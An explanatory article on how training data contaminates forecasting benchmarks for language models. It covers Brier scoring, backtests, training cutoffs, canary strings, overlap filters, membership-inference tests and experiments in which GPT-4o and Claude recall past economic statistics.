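# Contamination of forecasting benchmarks by training data: how to detect it and how to avoid it

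## How the answers to a forecasting test get into a model

A forecasting benchmark is a set of questions about events and a rule for scoring the probabilities that forecasters give. Researchers use these benchmarks to compare human forecasters and, more recently, to measure large language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model learns by predicting the next word across a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and it retains what it learns in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If that text already describes how an event turned out, a question about the event may no longer test forecasting, because a correct answer looks the same whether the model reasoned from the evidence or repeated the result.

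### Questions, probabilities and scores

Each item in a test consists of a question, a date and criterion for settling it, and information from before the forecast. The forecaster gives a probability, which the evaluator scores once the result is known. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) add that a forecast is admissible only if it depends on nothing outside the permitted information. They call it feature leakage when later information enters through the inputs, for example when a web search returns too recent a page, and parametric leakage when that information is already in the model's parameters. Parametric leakage is harder to spot because checking the input doesn't reveal it.

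The usual score for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability of "yes" and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Evaluators average this score over all the questions, and lower is better. A forecaster who answers 50% every time gets 0.25.

One possible test question is whether the United States would enter a recession in 2023. Many economists expected one. In October 2022 Bloomberg Economics put the chance of a recession within twelve months at 100%, according to Axios' *Why everyone was so wrong about the 2023 economy* (2023), and Fortune (2023) gave the consensus odds as 65% for most of 2023. No recession came, so y = 0. A forecast of 65% scores 0.65² = 0.4225, and a forecast of 100% scores 1. A language model whose training data include the news of early 2024 can answer 1% and score 0.0001 without any grasp of economics. Even a vague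 memory can improve the score a lot, because the error is squared. If a model would have answered 65% without that memory, and a vague impression that 2023 was a good year lowers its answer to 33%, its score drops from 0.42 to 0.11.

The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards forecasters for stating the true chance of an event. If that chance is q, the expected score for stating p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p = q and there equals q(1 − q). So on events that were coin tosses, given everything anyone could know at the time, a forecaster without the results can't expect to average below 0.25, while one who has them can average zero. But nobody observes q, so an evaluator can't detect leaked answers just by looking for scores below the minimum. The minimum also varies with q, and is only 0.0475 for events with a 5% chance. This is one reason why Paleka, Goel and colleagues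 (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn against comparing Brier scores across sets of questions with different base rates.

### Backtests and training cutoffs

The cleanest way to test a forecaster is live evaluation, which means recording its forecasts before the results exist and then waiting, but this is slow. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models on upcoming US economic statistics for six months. By the time they published, OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 and Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4.6.

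So researchers mostly run backtests. The evaluator picks a past date, the as-of date, and asks the model to forecast from there, using questions whose results are already on record. Scoring is immediate, and a new model can take the same test on the day of its release. Finance has a further reason to look backwards. Markets change and outcomes are noisy, and Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, point out that the short stretch since a recent model's training may not be enough to tell skill from luck. How well backtests predict live performance across financial tasks is still unclear, according to *FinForesight* (2026). (Some backtests also give answers away by their design, since a careful forecaster can deduce the result from the fact that somebody was able to score the question.)

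Whether a model could have learned a result in training depends on its training cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or no text. An early version of GPT-4 has a cutoff of September 2021, so the recession question, with an as-of date of 1 January 2023, is a real forecast for it, though the model lacks more than a year of news before that date. GPT-4o has a stated cutoff of October 2023, so its training data may cover most of the year in question. GPT-5's stated cutoff is September 2024, well after the result was known.

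A stated cutoff is only a rough guide. Developers publish it to tell users when answers become unreliable, as Paleka and colleagues note, and it may cover only the main stage of training, after which developers can still add smaller amounts of newer data. Paleka and colleagues told GPT-4o that its cutoff was November 2023, a month later than the official one, and it then correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to 15 November. They concede that it may have guessed, since the press had discussed the visit in October. They recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using the model's release date as the limit.

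A model's knowledge can also end before its stated cutoff. Llama-3.3-70B has a stated cutoff of December 2023, but Qian and colleagues found that its accuracy on dated facts about the US economy falls to chance after mid-2021. A stated cutoff describes what went into the training data, and a model doesn't retain all of it. The effective cutoff may not be a single date either, since earlier work reviewed in *OracleProto* (2026) found that it varies by topic.

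### The test, the results and other people's forecasts

Several kinds of text in the training data can help a model with a backtest, and distinguishing them is useful because a remedy for one may not work for another.

One way the answers get into a model is through the test itself. Researchers post their questions online, often with the answers, and developers collect these files when they gather training data from the web. Benchmark contamination is the presence of a test's own questions or answers in a model's training data. It can affect any kind of benchmark, from school mathematics to law exams, and developers can reduce it by finding and removing the files.

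Forecasting has a worse problem, outcome contamination, which occurs when training data contains text that reveals how a forecast event turned out, whether or not the test itself was ever there. Ordinary news articles can cause it. In December 2023, Axios reported that the expected recession had not arrived. On 25 January 2024, Paul Wiseman of the Associated Press reported in *America shocks economists again with 3.3% fourth-quarter GDP growth* (Wiseman, 2024) that the US economy had grown 2.5% in 2023, and had grown at an annual pace of 2% or more for six quarters in a row. Neither article is about a benchmark, so a filter that searches for the wording of test questions would let both through, but a model trained on them could use them to answer the recession question.

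Articles in the training data can leak an answer if the model learns from them to connect an event with what followed, even if it reproduces none of their sentences. *TEMPO* (2026) uses this point to distinguish this kind of leakage from ordinary data contamination. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a company that announces a loan. The training data contain both the announcement and later articles about the jump in the share price, so the model learns to associate the two. When an evaluator shows it the announcement and asks where the price will go, the later articles have already influenced its answer.

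Sometimes the answers leak in even though the model isn't asked to forecast anything. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, imagine a model that classifies the mood of a 2007 newspaper article about housing. If it were trained only on text up to 2007, it might call the article optimistic, but if its training text included the 2008 financial crisis, it might call the same article negative. An economist who then used that label to "predict" house prices would be using knowledge of the crisis without noticing, even though the article itself is legitimate input.

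Human forecasts of the same questions can also enter training data. Many benchmarks take their questions from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, or from forecasting sites, where people post probabilities and argue about them in public. Metaculus' *Will the US enter a recession before the following dates?* (2022), a question page that opened in April 2022, drew 462 forecasters and 241 comments. It now shows the result for 2023 ("No") next to the crowd's probabilities for the two following years. Commentators copy such numbers elsewhere. *2023 prediction evaluations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes through a long list of questions and gives the market price in February 2023, the reason for each bet and the outcome. On one question about inflation, the market price was 27% in February and 13% in June, and the author bet on "yes" and lost.

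A model can use forecasts made before the as-of date without breaking any rule, since a forecast is not a result and human forecasters look at the odds too. But this weakens the comparison with humans. Paleka and colleagues argue that if the model has absorbed the crowd's probabilities, a finding that it "matches the crowd" is circular. Crowd forecasts are useful inputs because they are good. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that the market price is the most powerful single input a model can get on market questions in ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws partly on prediction markets. Paleka and colleagues would rather give the model the past market price openly and measure how much it improves on that price.

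Prices from after the as-of date, however, leak information about the result. By June 2023, the inflation market's price reflected four more months of news than it had in February. A model trained on the June price has some of that later information when it forecasts as of February, even if its training data never mention the final result.

### Why the text and the result agree

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe the mechanism as a common cause. Events after the as-of date both settle the question and lead people to write about them. Zhang and Stadie call the text from between the as-of date and the training cutoff "bridge" data, because it carries information about the result into the model. The model's answers can therefore match the results even if nothing passes between the test and the training data in either direction.

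In the recession case, American consumers kept spending and employers kept hiring throughout 2023. This led both to the growth figures that settled the question and to a year of articles about busy shops, low unemployment and economists revising their forecasts upwards. If a developer deleted every sentence that mentions GDP or the word "recession", a model trained on the rest would still learn that 2023 went better than people had feared, and its probability would move in the right direction. Zhang and Stadie distinguish answer leakage, where the model has memorised the outcome itself, from evidence leakage, where it has absorbed later information that only correlates with the outcome.

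Keeping the questions secret therefore doesn't protect a backtest. An evaluator could write them today and show them to nobody, and a model could still have learned the answers if its training cutoff falls after the outcomes became known.

Lookahead bias is the error in a measured forecasting result that comes from information after the as-of date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues say that a task exhibits lookahead bias if the model would answer differently from one trained in the same way but only on text up to the as-of date. For the large commercial models, this second model does not exist, so evaluators have to assess the difference indirectly.

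Zhang and Stadie treat a backtest score as a mixture of three components: skill, which the evaluator wants to measure; lookahead bias, which the evaluator wants to remove; and recency, a model's legitimately better knowledge of the period close to its training cutoff. A model trained up to October 2023 has fresh background for a question about November 2023, such as who holds office, where interest rates stand, and which wars are going on. For a question about 2026, that background is out of date. Before the cutoff, training data also tend to cover recent years more densely than distant ones. Recency and lookahead bias both depend on how far a question lies from the cutoff, and Zhang and Stadie prove that an evaluator cannot separate the three components using scores alone.

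High accuracy doesn't prove contamination either. A model that beats other forecasters in a backtest may just be good at forecasting. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) point out in *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that forecasters took an interest in language models precisely because the models might be good at prediction.

### Why economic numbers are so exposed

Zhao and colleagues observe that headline statistics such as GDP and consumer prices are among the most widely reported numbers, and news stories repeat old values every time a new one comes out. Wiseman's article is a typical example. Besides growth for 2023, it gives growth for 2022 and for each of the last two quarters, inflation in June 2022 and December 2023, the central bank's interest rate, monthly job creation, and how long unemployment had stayed below 4%. This one article, of ordinary length, contains the answers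 to perhaps ten questions that an evaluator might put in a backtest. Each answer is short and exact, and the name of a series and a date are enough to identify it.

Qian and colleagues tested how much of this information models retain by asking them to pick the right value for dated facts about US economic statistics, share prices and interest-rate decisions between 1999 and 2026. To limit credit for guessing, they dropped numerical questions that a model could answer by repeating the previous month's value, and weighted the interest-rate questions so that always answering "unchanged" would score no better than chance. GPT-5 got 76% right, compared with about 27% for guessing, even though some of the facts date from after its training cutoff.

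In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) asked four models from 2026 whether they remembered the outcomes of 1,300 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They graded both the outcome and the supporting details in each answer. Across nine subject areas, recall appeared strongest for elections and economics.

Waiting for new data is a poor way to avoid contamination in tests of GDP forecasting, because the US government publishes a new quarter's GDP only four times a year. An economist who wants to test a model on forty new quarters has to wait ten years.

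## The BIG-bench marker string and the search for test documents in training data

Because new data is so scarce, evaluators have good reason to protect their existing tests and to detect when one has entered a model's training data. Most methods for doing this come from tests of coding, mathematics and language, and they search for documents from the test. The best-known case is BIG-bench (short for "Beyond the Imitation Game"), a public collection of more than 200 tasks for language models that hundreds of researchers put together in 2022.

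### A string that nobody would write by accident

The BIG-bench files would be on the open web, where developers collect training data, so the organisers put a canary string in each task, a unique random string that marks the file as test material. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) calls it a GUID, a random identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits. There are roughly 3 × 10³⁸ possible strings of that length, so a person or model that has never seen this one will not produce it by chance.

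Developers are supposed to search every document for the string before training and discard those that contain it. Some discard more than that. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the report published alongside the model), Anthropic describes dropping whole collections of associated documents when the string appears in them.

An evaluator can also test a finished model by asking it for the string. Testers tend to ask first what a canary string is, then whether the model knows the one in BIG-bench, and then what that string is. Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, gave the correct digits after three questions of this kind. The tester has to turn off web search, because otherwise the model may look the string up. The tester also has to check every digit, because models can make strings up. GPT-4o-mini, for example, answered with a short hexadecimal number that a Google search could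 not find.

### Models that reproduce the string

OpenAI disclosed in a footnote to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that portions of BIG-bench had got into the training data by mistake, and that it had therefore left the benchmark out of its results. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024), a blog post, relays a more detailed test of GPT-4-base, the model before OpenAI turned it into a chatbot. GPT-4-base could reproduce the marker string, and for 4 of the 19 tasks tested, it also reproduced large portions of the task's code. One of those four was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles meant to measure reasoning about unfamiliar problems.

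Later models can still reproduce the string. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post on LessWrong, lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and adds two models from November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

The explanation in Gemini's case is that Google doesn't filter by the string, as Dave Orr of Google confirmed. In the discussion below the post, someone with direct knowledge of Gemini defended the policy, saying that Google searches its training data for the text of benchmark questions, which should catch a question even in a document that lacks the string. The post objects that Google can only search for benchmarks it has thought of. Both points seem right. Each method can catch documents that the other misses, so a developer could run both, which the defender of Google's approach would also prefer.

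The string's presence in Claude Opus 4.5's training data is harder to explain, because Anthropic lists it among the strings it filtered on. Nobody outside the company knows how it got through. It may have been altered, for instance by a line break, so that an exact search missed it. Anthropic acknowledges that unusual formatting let some test documents past its filters. Its practice since then is less clear, because the account of training data in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions deduplication and classification but not canary strings.

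### What a recited string proves

If a model recites the string, at least one document containing it was in the training data, but that document may not have been a test file. People quote the string in blog posts about evaluation, and the makers of other benchmarks have copied it into their own files, so Gemini 3 Pro could have learned it without seeing any BIG-bench tasks. The evidence of contamination is stronger for GPT-4 because it includes OpenAI's admission and the recited code. Even then, a recited string doesn't show how many points the model gained.

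A model's failure to recite the string is weaker evidence than a successful recitation. A model may not memorize a string that it saw only once or twice, and developers can train a model not to output it. Filtering by the string also removes the documents that contain it but leaves in any copies that lack it, so the resulting model fails the recitation test but may still have learned the questions.

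Test material can easily be copied without the marker string. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* gives two examples: transcripts in which a model works through benchmark problems, and ornithologists discussing the answer to a test question about hummingbirds. Someone who translates a question into Spanish or rewords it for a lecture has no reason to include the string.

Anthropic found a clear case of contamination while testing Claude Opus 4.5 on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for schools. One problem asked for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. The model made a mistake, got 27,903 and 32,768, and wrote that they add up to 237. Their sum is 60,671, but 237 is the correct answer to the competition problem. Anthropic took this as a sign of memorisation, searched the training data, and found reworded AIME questions, official solutions and answers written by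 other models, all of which its filters had missed. It now asks people who publish tests or models' answers to attach canary strings to them.

### Searching for shared word sequences

A developer who has both the test and the training data can compare them directly, usually by looking for n-grams (sequences of n consecutive words) that occur in both. For GPT-3, OpenAI used sequences of 13 words. The developer looks up words 1 to 13 of a test question in the training data, then words 2 to 14, and so on, and marks the question as contaminated if any sequence matches. The developer then scores the model again on the remaining questions. If the score drops, the contaminated questions were probably inflating it.

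In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, OpenAI concluded from this comparison that either it had greatly overcounted contamination or contamination had little effect. Some matches were false, such as palindromes like "kayak" in puzzles that asked the model to reverse or unscramble a word. Others were real, including 132 Winograd schemas (short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to), although these appeared in the training data in a different format. Five language benchmarks were almost entirely in the training data, so OpenAI had no clean remainder to score and reported no results for them.

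Anthropic's filter for Claude Opus 4.5 drops a document if more than 40% of its 20-token sequences overlap with a test. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model processes. For multiple-choice tests, the filter drops documents that contain five or more exact question-and-answer pairs.

All of these searches compare wording. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much such searches miss, using the published training data of the model Olmo 3. For each problem in two programming benchmarks, CodeForces and MBPP, they found the training texts closest to it in meaning and had a second model judge whether learning to solve one would be enough to solve the other. All the MBPP problems and 76% of the CodeForces problems had at least one such duplicate. They then ran developers' published filters on these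 duplicates.

| Filter | Share of CodeForces duplicates removed | Share of MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: shared 13-word sequences | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| GPT-4: shared 50-character sequences | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3: full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All methods tested, together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These figures somewhat understate how well the filters work. The Olmo team had already cleaned the data, so the duplicates are mostly ones that an earlier filter had missed, and the definition of a duplicate is broad enough to include a more general problem with the same solution. But this kind of text can inflate a benchmark's score. Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on data in which 4 items in 10,000 were reworded duplicates, about the rate they had found in Olmo's data. Scores on MuSR, a reasoning test, rose by 10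 to 11 percentage points on questions whose duplicates they had left out of the training data.

The effect isn't always so large. *Benchmark Contamination*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic found that its training data contained most of the question-and-answer pairs from CharXiv, a test about charts in scientific papers. Anthropic then changed 100 questions or images by hand, keeping the difficulty about the same. Three models, including two from other companies, did slightly better on the changed versions, which suggests that memorisation had not helped them much.

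Evaluators can't use this method for forecasting questions, because they can change the numbers in a chart to make an equally difficult question but can't change whether the United States entered a recession in 2023. Forecasting questions are also short. "Will the US enter a recession in 2023?" has eight words, so a search for 13-word sequences can't find it.

### Does the model expect the published order?

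Outsiders usually have no access to a model's training data. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that needs only the probabilities that the model assigns to a text. The test uses the order of the questions in a published file. If that order is arbitrary, a model that was not trained on the file should assign it no higher probability, on average, than any other order. Training on the file may cause a model to memorise the published order and so assign it a higher probability.

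The evaluator first cuts the list into blocks, say 50 blocks of 20 questions each. For each block, the evaluator computes the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the questions in the published order. The evaluator then shuffles the block's questions about 50 times, computes the same figure for each shuffled order, and averages the results. Subtracting that average from the figure for the published order gives one difference per block. A one-sided t-test then shows whether the mean of the 50 differences is above zero by more than chance would explain.

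A simpler test would be to shuffle the whole list many times and check how high the published order ranks. But with 99 shuffles, the p-value (the probability of getting a result at least that extreme by chance) can't fall below 1 in 100. In one trial, Oren and colleagues reached a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ using blocks. The simpler test would have needed about 50 billion shuffles to match it.

They checked the method on a model whose training data they had contaminated themselves. They trained this 1.4-billion-parameter model from scratch on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets, most of about 1,000 questions, each inserted between 1 and 100 times. The test detected every set that appeared ten times or more, and sometimes a set that appeared only twice. An audit of four public models then found little evidence of widespread contamination. But *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a comparison of models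 across many languages, used the same method and found contamination, at a significance level of 0.001, in every model it tested except the base version of Google's Gemma. The flagged models included instruction-trained versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral, and the flagged test sets were multilingual.

The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the order of the questions is arbitrary, but people often list forecasting questions by date or topic. News runs forwards in time, so a model may assign a higher probability to a chronological list than to a shuffled one even if it has never seen the file. Whoever publishes the questions can fix this by shuffling them first, as Oren and colleagues did with their own test sets. Even then, the method detects only exposure to the file, so it would miss a model that learned every result from newspapers.

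### Min-K%: looking at the least expected words

Membership inference estimates from a model's outputs whether a given text was in the model's training data. It works on a single text and doesn't need a list of questions. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), by researchers at the University of Washington and Princeton, proposed a well-known method called Min-K% Prob. The method assumes that a text outside the training data will usually contain a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, and that a text from the training data will contain fewer.

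To compute the score, the evaluator takes each token of the text and looks up the probability that the model gave it, considering all the tokens before it. The evaluator keeps only the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages their logarithms:

Min-K%(x) = (1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here the sum covers only the tokens kept, and N is their number. A score closer to zero means that even the hardest words came as little surprise, so if the score is above a chosen threshold, the evaluator labels the text "seen". (*Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), which uses Min-K% to check that its own test questions are new to the models, prints this rule the wrong way round.)

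This example uses the sentence "The US economy grew 2.5 percent in 2023, defying forecasts" and counts each of its ten words as one token. With K = 20, the score is the average for the two least probable words. The probabilities below are invented, and words not in the table all have a probability of at least 0.2 in every model.

| Model | "US" | "2.5" | "defying" | Two lowest logarithms | Score |
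|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: never saw the sentence or the figure | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.001 | −6.91 and −3.91 | −5.41 |
| B: saw the sentence in training | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | −3.00 and −2.30 | −2.65 |
| C: read the growth figure in other articles | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.001 | −6.91 and −2.30 | −4.61 |

With a threshold of −4, the evaluator correctly labels the sentence "unseen" for models A and C and "seen" for model B. C's training data did not contain this sentence, but other text in it stated how much the economy grew, so a backtest question about growth in 2023 is as contaminated for C as it is for B.

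The method also makes mistakes. Suppose the sentence ended in "beating forecasts", and model A gave the more ordinary word "beating" a probability of 0.05. The two lowest logarithms would then be −3.91 and −3.00, and the score would be −3.45, so the evaluator would wrongly conclude that A had seen the sentence. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Min-K% tends to mistake texts made of common words for training data.

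### The dates did the work

To choose a threshold or test whether the method works, researchers need texts they know a model has seen and texts they know it hasn't. The 2023 paper on Min-K% introduced WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia pages about events, for this purpose. Its labels are based on timestamps, as *Gap-K%* (2026) explains. Old pages count as seen, because most developers train on Wikipedia, and pages from after the models' training count as unseen.

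This makes the labels reliable but spoils the comparison, since old and new pages differ in many other ways. New pages mention later years, new officeholders and new products, to which an older model assigns low probability. A page may therefore score low only because it is about something recent. In 2024 Duan and colleagues traced apparent successes of membership inference to shifts like this one. When they took the seen and unseen texts from the same sources, the methods did barely better than guessing in most settings. In the same year, Das, Zhang and Tramèr tested classifiers that used only the texts, for example the dates mentioned in them, and no language model. These classifiers separated "seen" from "unseen" texts better than the published methods did.

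A backtest inherently has this flaw, because the evaluator uses a date to decide which questions are clean. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model with a training cutoff at the end of 2022 has memorised financial news. The evaluator computes Min-K% scores for articles from 2022 and 2023, and the 2022 articles score higher. The higher scores don't prove that the model saw those articles, because the 2023 articles are full of things that were new that year, such as the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. The model would probably assign the 2023 articles lower probability even if its developer had left all of the 2022 articles out of the training data.

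A fair comparison would need articles from the same weeks, some that the developer trained on and some that it didn't. Researchers can make this comparison for models trained on the Pile, a published collection of text, and Duan and colleagues built their test set, MIMIR, around such models. Commercial developers don't publish what they trained on, so outsiders can't do the same for their models.

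Newer methods have mostly refined the score. Min-K%++ adjusts each token's probability for how the model spread its probability over the alternatives. This requires the full list of those probabilities, which isn't available for closed models. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* offers a correction that doesn't need the full list. *Gap-K%*, from January 2026, measures how much less likely the actual token was than the model's top prediction. Its evaluation uses MIMIR as well as WikiMIA, so the results don't depend entirely on date-based labels.

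Rewording still makes texts harder to detect. In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), Min-K% averaged between 56 and 62 out of 100 across five models on original texts of various lengths, and 3 to 5 points lower on paraphrases of the same texts. Scores this low are too weak to establish whether any single article was in the training data, and the facts in a forecasting test reach the model in hundreds of different wordings.

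### A number can't carry a label

Adding a canary string to a forecasting benchmark would have little downside and would help keep the question file, and any answers in it, out of training data. An order test could then show whether the file had got in anyway, as long as the questions were in random order.

None of these methods addresses outcome contamination. The thousands of pages that report the inflation rate for December 2023 don't contain the marker string, and a developer wouldn't want to delete them, since people expect a chatbot to know recent inflation. Zhang and Stadie make the related point that clean-reference methods from ordinary benchmarks don't carry over to backtests, because whether a backtest question is clean depends on its date, not on whether a particular text was in the training data.

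Even a developer with full access to the training data may not establish whether it contains the test documents. Claude Mythos 5.1 has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, and Anthropic tested it on 49 mathematics problems, each drawn from an identifiable research abstract posted that same month. Anthropic wrote that some of the abstracts might have been in the training data and that it had not checked. An inflation figure has no such document to search for, so an evaluator has to ask the model for the number to find out whether the model has memorised it.

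## GPT-4o and Claude reciting past economic statistics

The simplest test is a recall query, which gives a model only a name and a date and asks for the value. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o tens of thousands of these queries about dates between 1990 and early 2025. A typical query built from their template is "What was the unemployment rate in May, 2015? Provide your best estimate." GPT-4o had to return a number and its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. In the basic version, it was given no news or earlier values, so an exact answer had to come from its parameters.

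For dates after GPT-4o's cutoff of October 2023, the researchers also falsely told it that its training data ran to the end of 2025. This presumably discouraged refusals, though GPT-4o still gave no value for the S&P 500 share index on 62 of 354 trading days.

### Errors before and after the cutoff

The table shows the average size of GPT-4o's errors, in percentage points. For comparison, the last column gives the error from always guessing the statistic's average for the whole period.

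| Statistic | January 1990 to September 2023 | October 2023 to February 2025 | Always guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 | 0.26 | 1.34 |
| Inflation | 0.04 | 0.38 | 1.13 |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | 0.06 | 0.48 | 1.62 |
| GDP growth | 0.15 | 0.95 | 1.93 |

Unemployment figures have one decimal place, so an average error of 0.03 means that GPT-4o got most months exactly right. Its errors after the cutoff are much larger, but still modest because these statistics change slowly. A model can stay within a few tenths of a point for the next year by guessing close to the autumn 2023 unemployment rate. The jump in error at the cutoff is therefore better evidence of memorization than the small errors before it. For GDP, the post-cutoff figure covers only six quarters, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues warn against relying on samples that small.

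Daily share prices are a harder test because a vague idea of the period isn't enough to guess them. GPT-4o's answers for the S&P 500's closing value were off by an average of 0.61% for dates before the cutoff and 16.87% for dates after it, and nearly all the later answers were too low. When the researchers added the previous two days' closing values to the question, the errors before and after the cutoff became similar (0.50% and 0.64%), since the index usually closes near the previous day's value. But GPT-4o got the direction of the day's move right 81% of the time before the cutoff and 54% after it.

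The researchers also gave GPT-4o the front-page headlines from a single day's Wall Street Journal, about nine per prompt, without the date. For days before the cutoff, it named the right month and year 90% of the time and the exact day 47% of the time. For later days, it got the month and year right 21% of the time and missed the date by more than a year on average. Removing the date from old headlines therefore usually doesn't prevent the model from working out when they were published.

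### Where recall is strong and where it is weak

GPT-4o recalled recent years best. Its average error for the monthly change in US payrolls (the number of people employed outside farming) was 66% over the whole period from 1990, but 0.00% over the last 108 months before the cutoff. For new housing construction, the error fell from 3.9% to 1.1%. Lopez-Lira and colleagues think the training data probably cover recent years more densely. GPT-4o also recalled euro-area inflation, with an average error of 0.06 points before the cutoff and 2.03 points after it.

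Share prices of large companies are also easier to recall than those of small ones. The researchers sorted American shares into five groups by market value and asked for month-end prices. Between 2014 and the cutoff, the average error was 3.2% for the largest companies and 15.2% for the smallest.

The results for seven giant technology companies are less regular. GPT-4o missed Meta's share price by only 0.4% on average, but Apple's by 36%. The researchers' explanation is that Apple's shares have traded for longer than Meta's, which have traded only since 2012. Share splits may also contribute. After a split, data providers restate the company's old prices, so two different prices for the same day appear on the web. Apple has split its shares several times, and GPT-4o's errors for Apple were nearly all too low, as they would be if it had recalled the lower, restated prices.

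### A test on embeddings

Some researchers use a model's embeddings instead of its answers. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text and can be used in an ordinary regression. To test whether embeddings also contain memorised results, Lopez-Lira and colleagues used an OpenAI model to embed sentences that stop just before a published number, such as the first estimate of US growth for the last quarter of 2020. They then fitted a regression to the latest five years of embeddings and published values, and used it to predict the next value. If the embeddings contained nothing useful, the regression should have done no better than a five-year average.

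The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with actual inflation and 0.93 with actual unemployment, while the five-year average had correlations of 0.33 and 0.39. The model showed no such advantage for GDP growth.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the recall queries. The regression did almost as well with embeddings of the date alone (0.88 for inflation), and it failed when the researchers shuffled the embeddings. They conclude that the embeddings associate dates with economic conditions. But neighbouring months may have similar embeddings, so the regression could learn to repeat roughly the latest value. That would work for inflation and unemployment, which change little from month to month, and fail for GDP growth, which fluctuates a lot. Comparing the predictions with the previous month's value, instead of a five-year average, would help decide between these explanations.

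### Claude 3.5 Sonnet's smoother version of history

Crane and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (training cutoff April 2024) for quarterly US statistics going back to the 1940s. They told it to reason step by step, asked each question ten times and averaged the answers. The table gives the root mean squared errors in percentage points, which weight large errors more heavily than a plain average would.

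| Decade | Unemployment | Inflation | GDP growth | Growth in industrial production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 0.36 | 1.46 | 3.68 | 13.45 |
| 1970s | 0.27 | 1.19 | 3.54 | 7.59 |
| 1990s | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 3.74 |
| 2010s | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 2.60 |

Claude recalled unemployment and recent inflation well. Its GDP figures followed booms and recessions but missed many of the quarterly swings. Crane and colleagues point out that the larger errors for early decades may partly reflect a more volatile economy, not just a shortage of old text. For most of the statistics, errors were also roughly twice as large in the last year before the cutoff. News reports appear immediately, but books and academic papers about a period take months or years, so a model's training data includes less about the final year.

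### First prints, revisions and release dates

Governments can revise a statistic after publishing it. The US government publishes its first estimate of a quarter's GDP growth, which economists call the first print, about a month after the quarter ends. The 3.3% that the Associated Press reported in January 2024 for the last quarter of 2023 was a first print. The government then revises the estimate as fuller data arrive, sometimes years later. A data vintage is the version of a statistic available at a given date.

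Crane and colleagues asked Claude for first prints and fully revised figures of GDP growth in separate queries, then compared its answers with the published numbers. For 1980 to 2019, its answers about revised growth best fit a mixture of 59% revised figure and 41% first print. When they asked for the first print, the mixture was 66% first print and 34% revised figure. A likely reason is that much of the text about GDP doesn't make clear which version it means.

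This mixing spoils a backtest that is meant to put the model in the position of a forecaster at the time. Suppose the first print for a quarter is 2%, and the government raises it to 3% two years later. With the weights above, Claude would recall the first print as about 2.3%. The extra 0.3 points come from a revision that no forecaster had seen at the time. They indicate that the economy was stronger than people then believed, which is useful for forecasting the next quarter. Putting the correct first print into the prompt doesn't remove the revised figure from the model's parameters.

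Claude's estimates for one quarter may also be influenced by results from neighbouring quarters. In another test, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve told Claude not to use any data from after the quarter it was estimating. They then compared its errors with the next quarter's surprise, which is actual growth minus the growth economists had predicted in a regular survey. If Claude used no later data, its errors should be unrelated to that surprise. In data from 1990 to 2024, excluding 2020, each point of unexpected growth in the next quarter was associated with an estimate about 0.16 points higher for the current quarter, after controlling for current, past and expected growth. The link disappeared without the controls, and the team calls the evidence preliminary.

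A simulated forecaster also has to know which figures were already out. For each day in a 60-week period starting in January 2014, the team asked Claude which month's figure was the latest available for 13 well-known indicators, such as retail sales and consumer prices. They counted a day as a failure if, for at least one indicator, more than half of Claude's answers named a month whose figure had not yet been published. Claude failed on 20.2% of days, although no single indicator failed on more than 7%. In early January 2015, for example, Claude wrongly assumed that the December unemployment report was already out. The report usually appears on the first Friday of the month, but that time it came out a week later, on 9 January.

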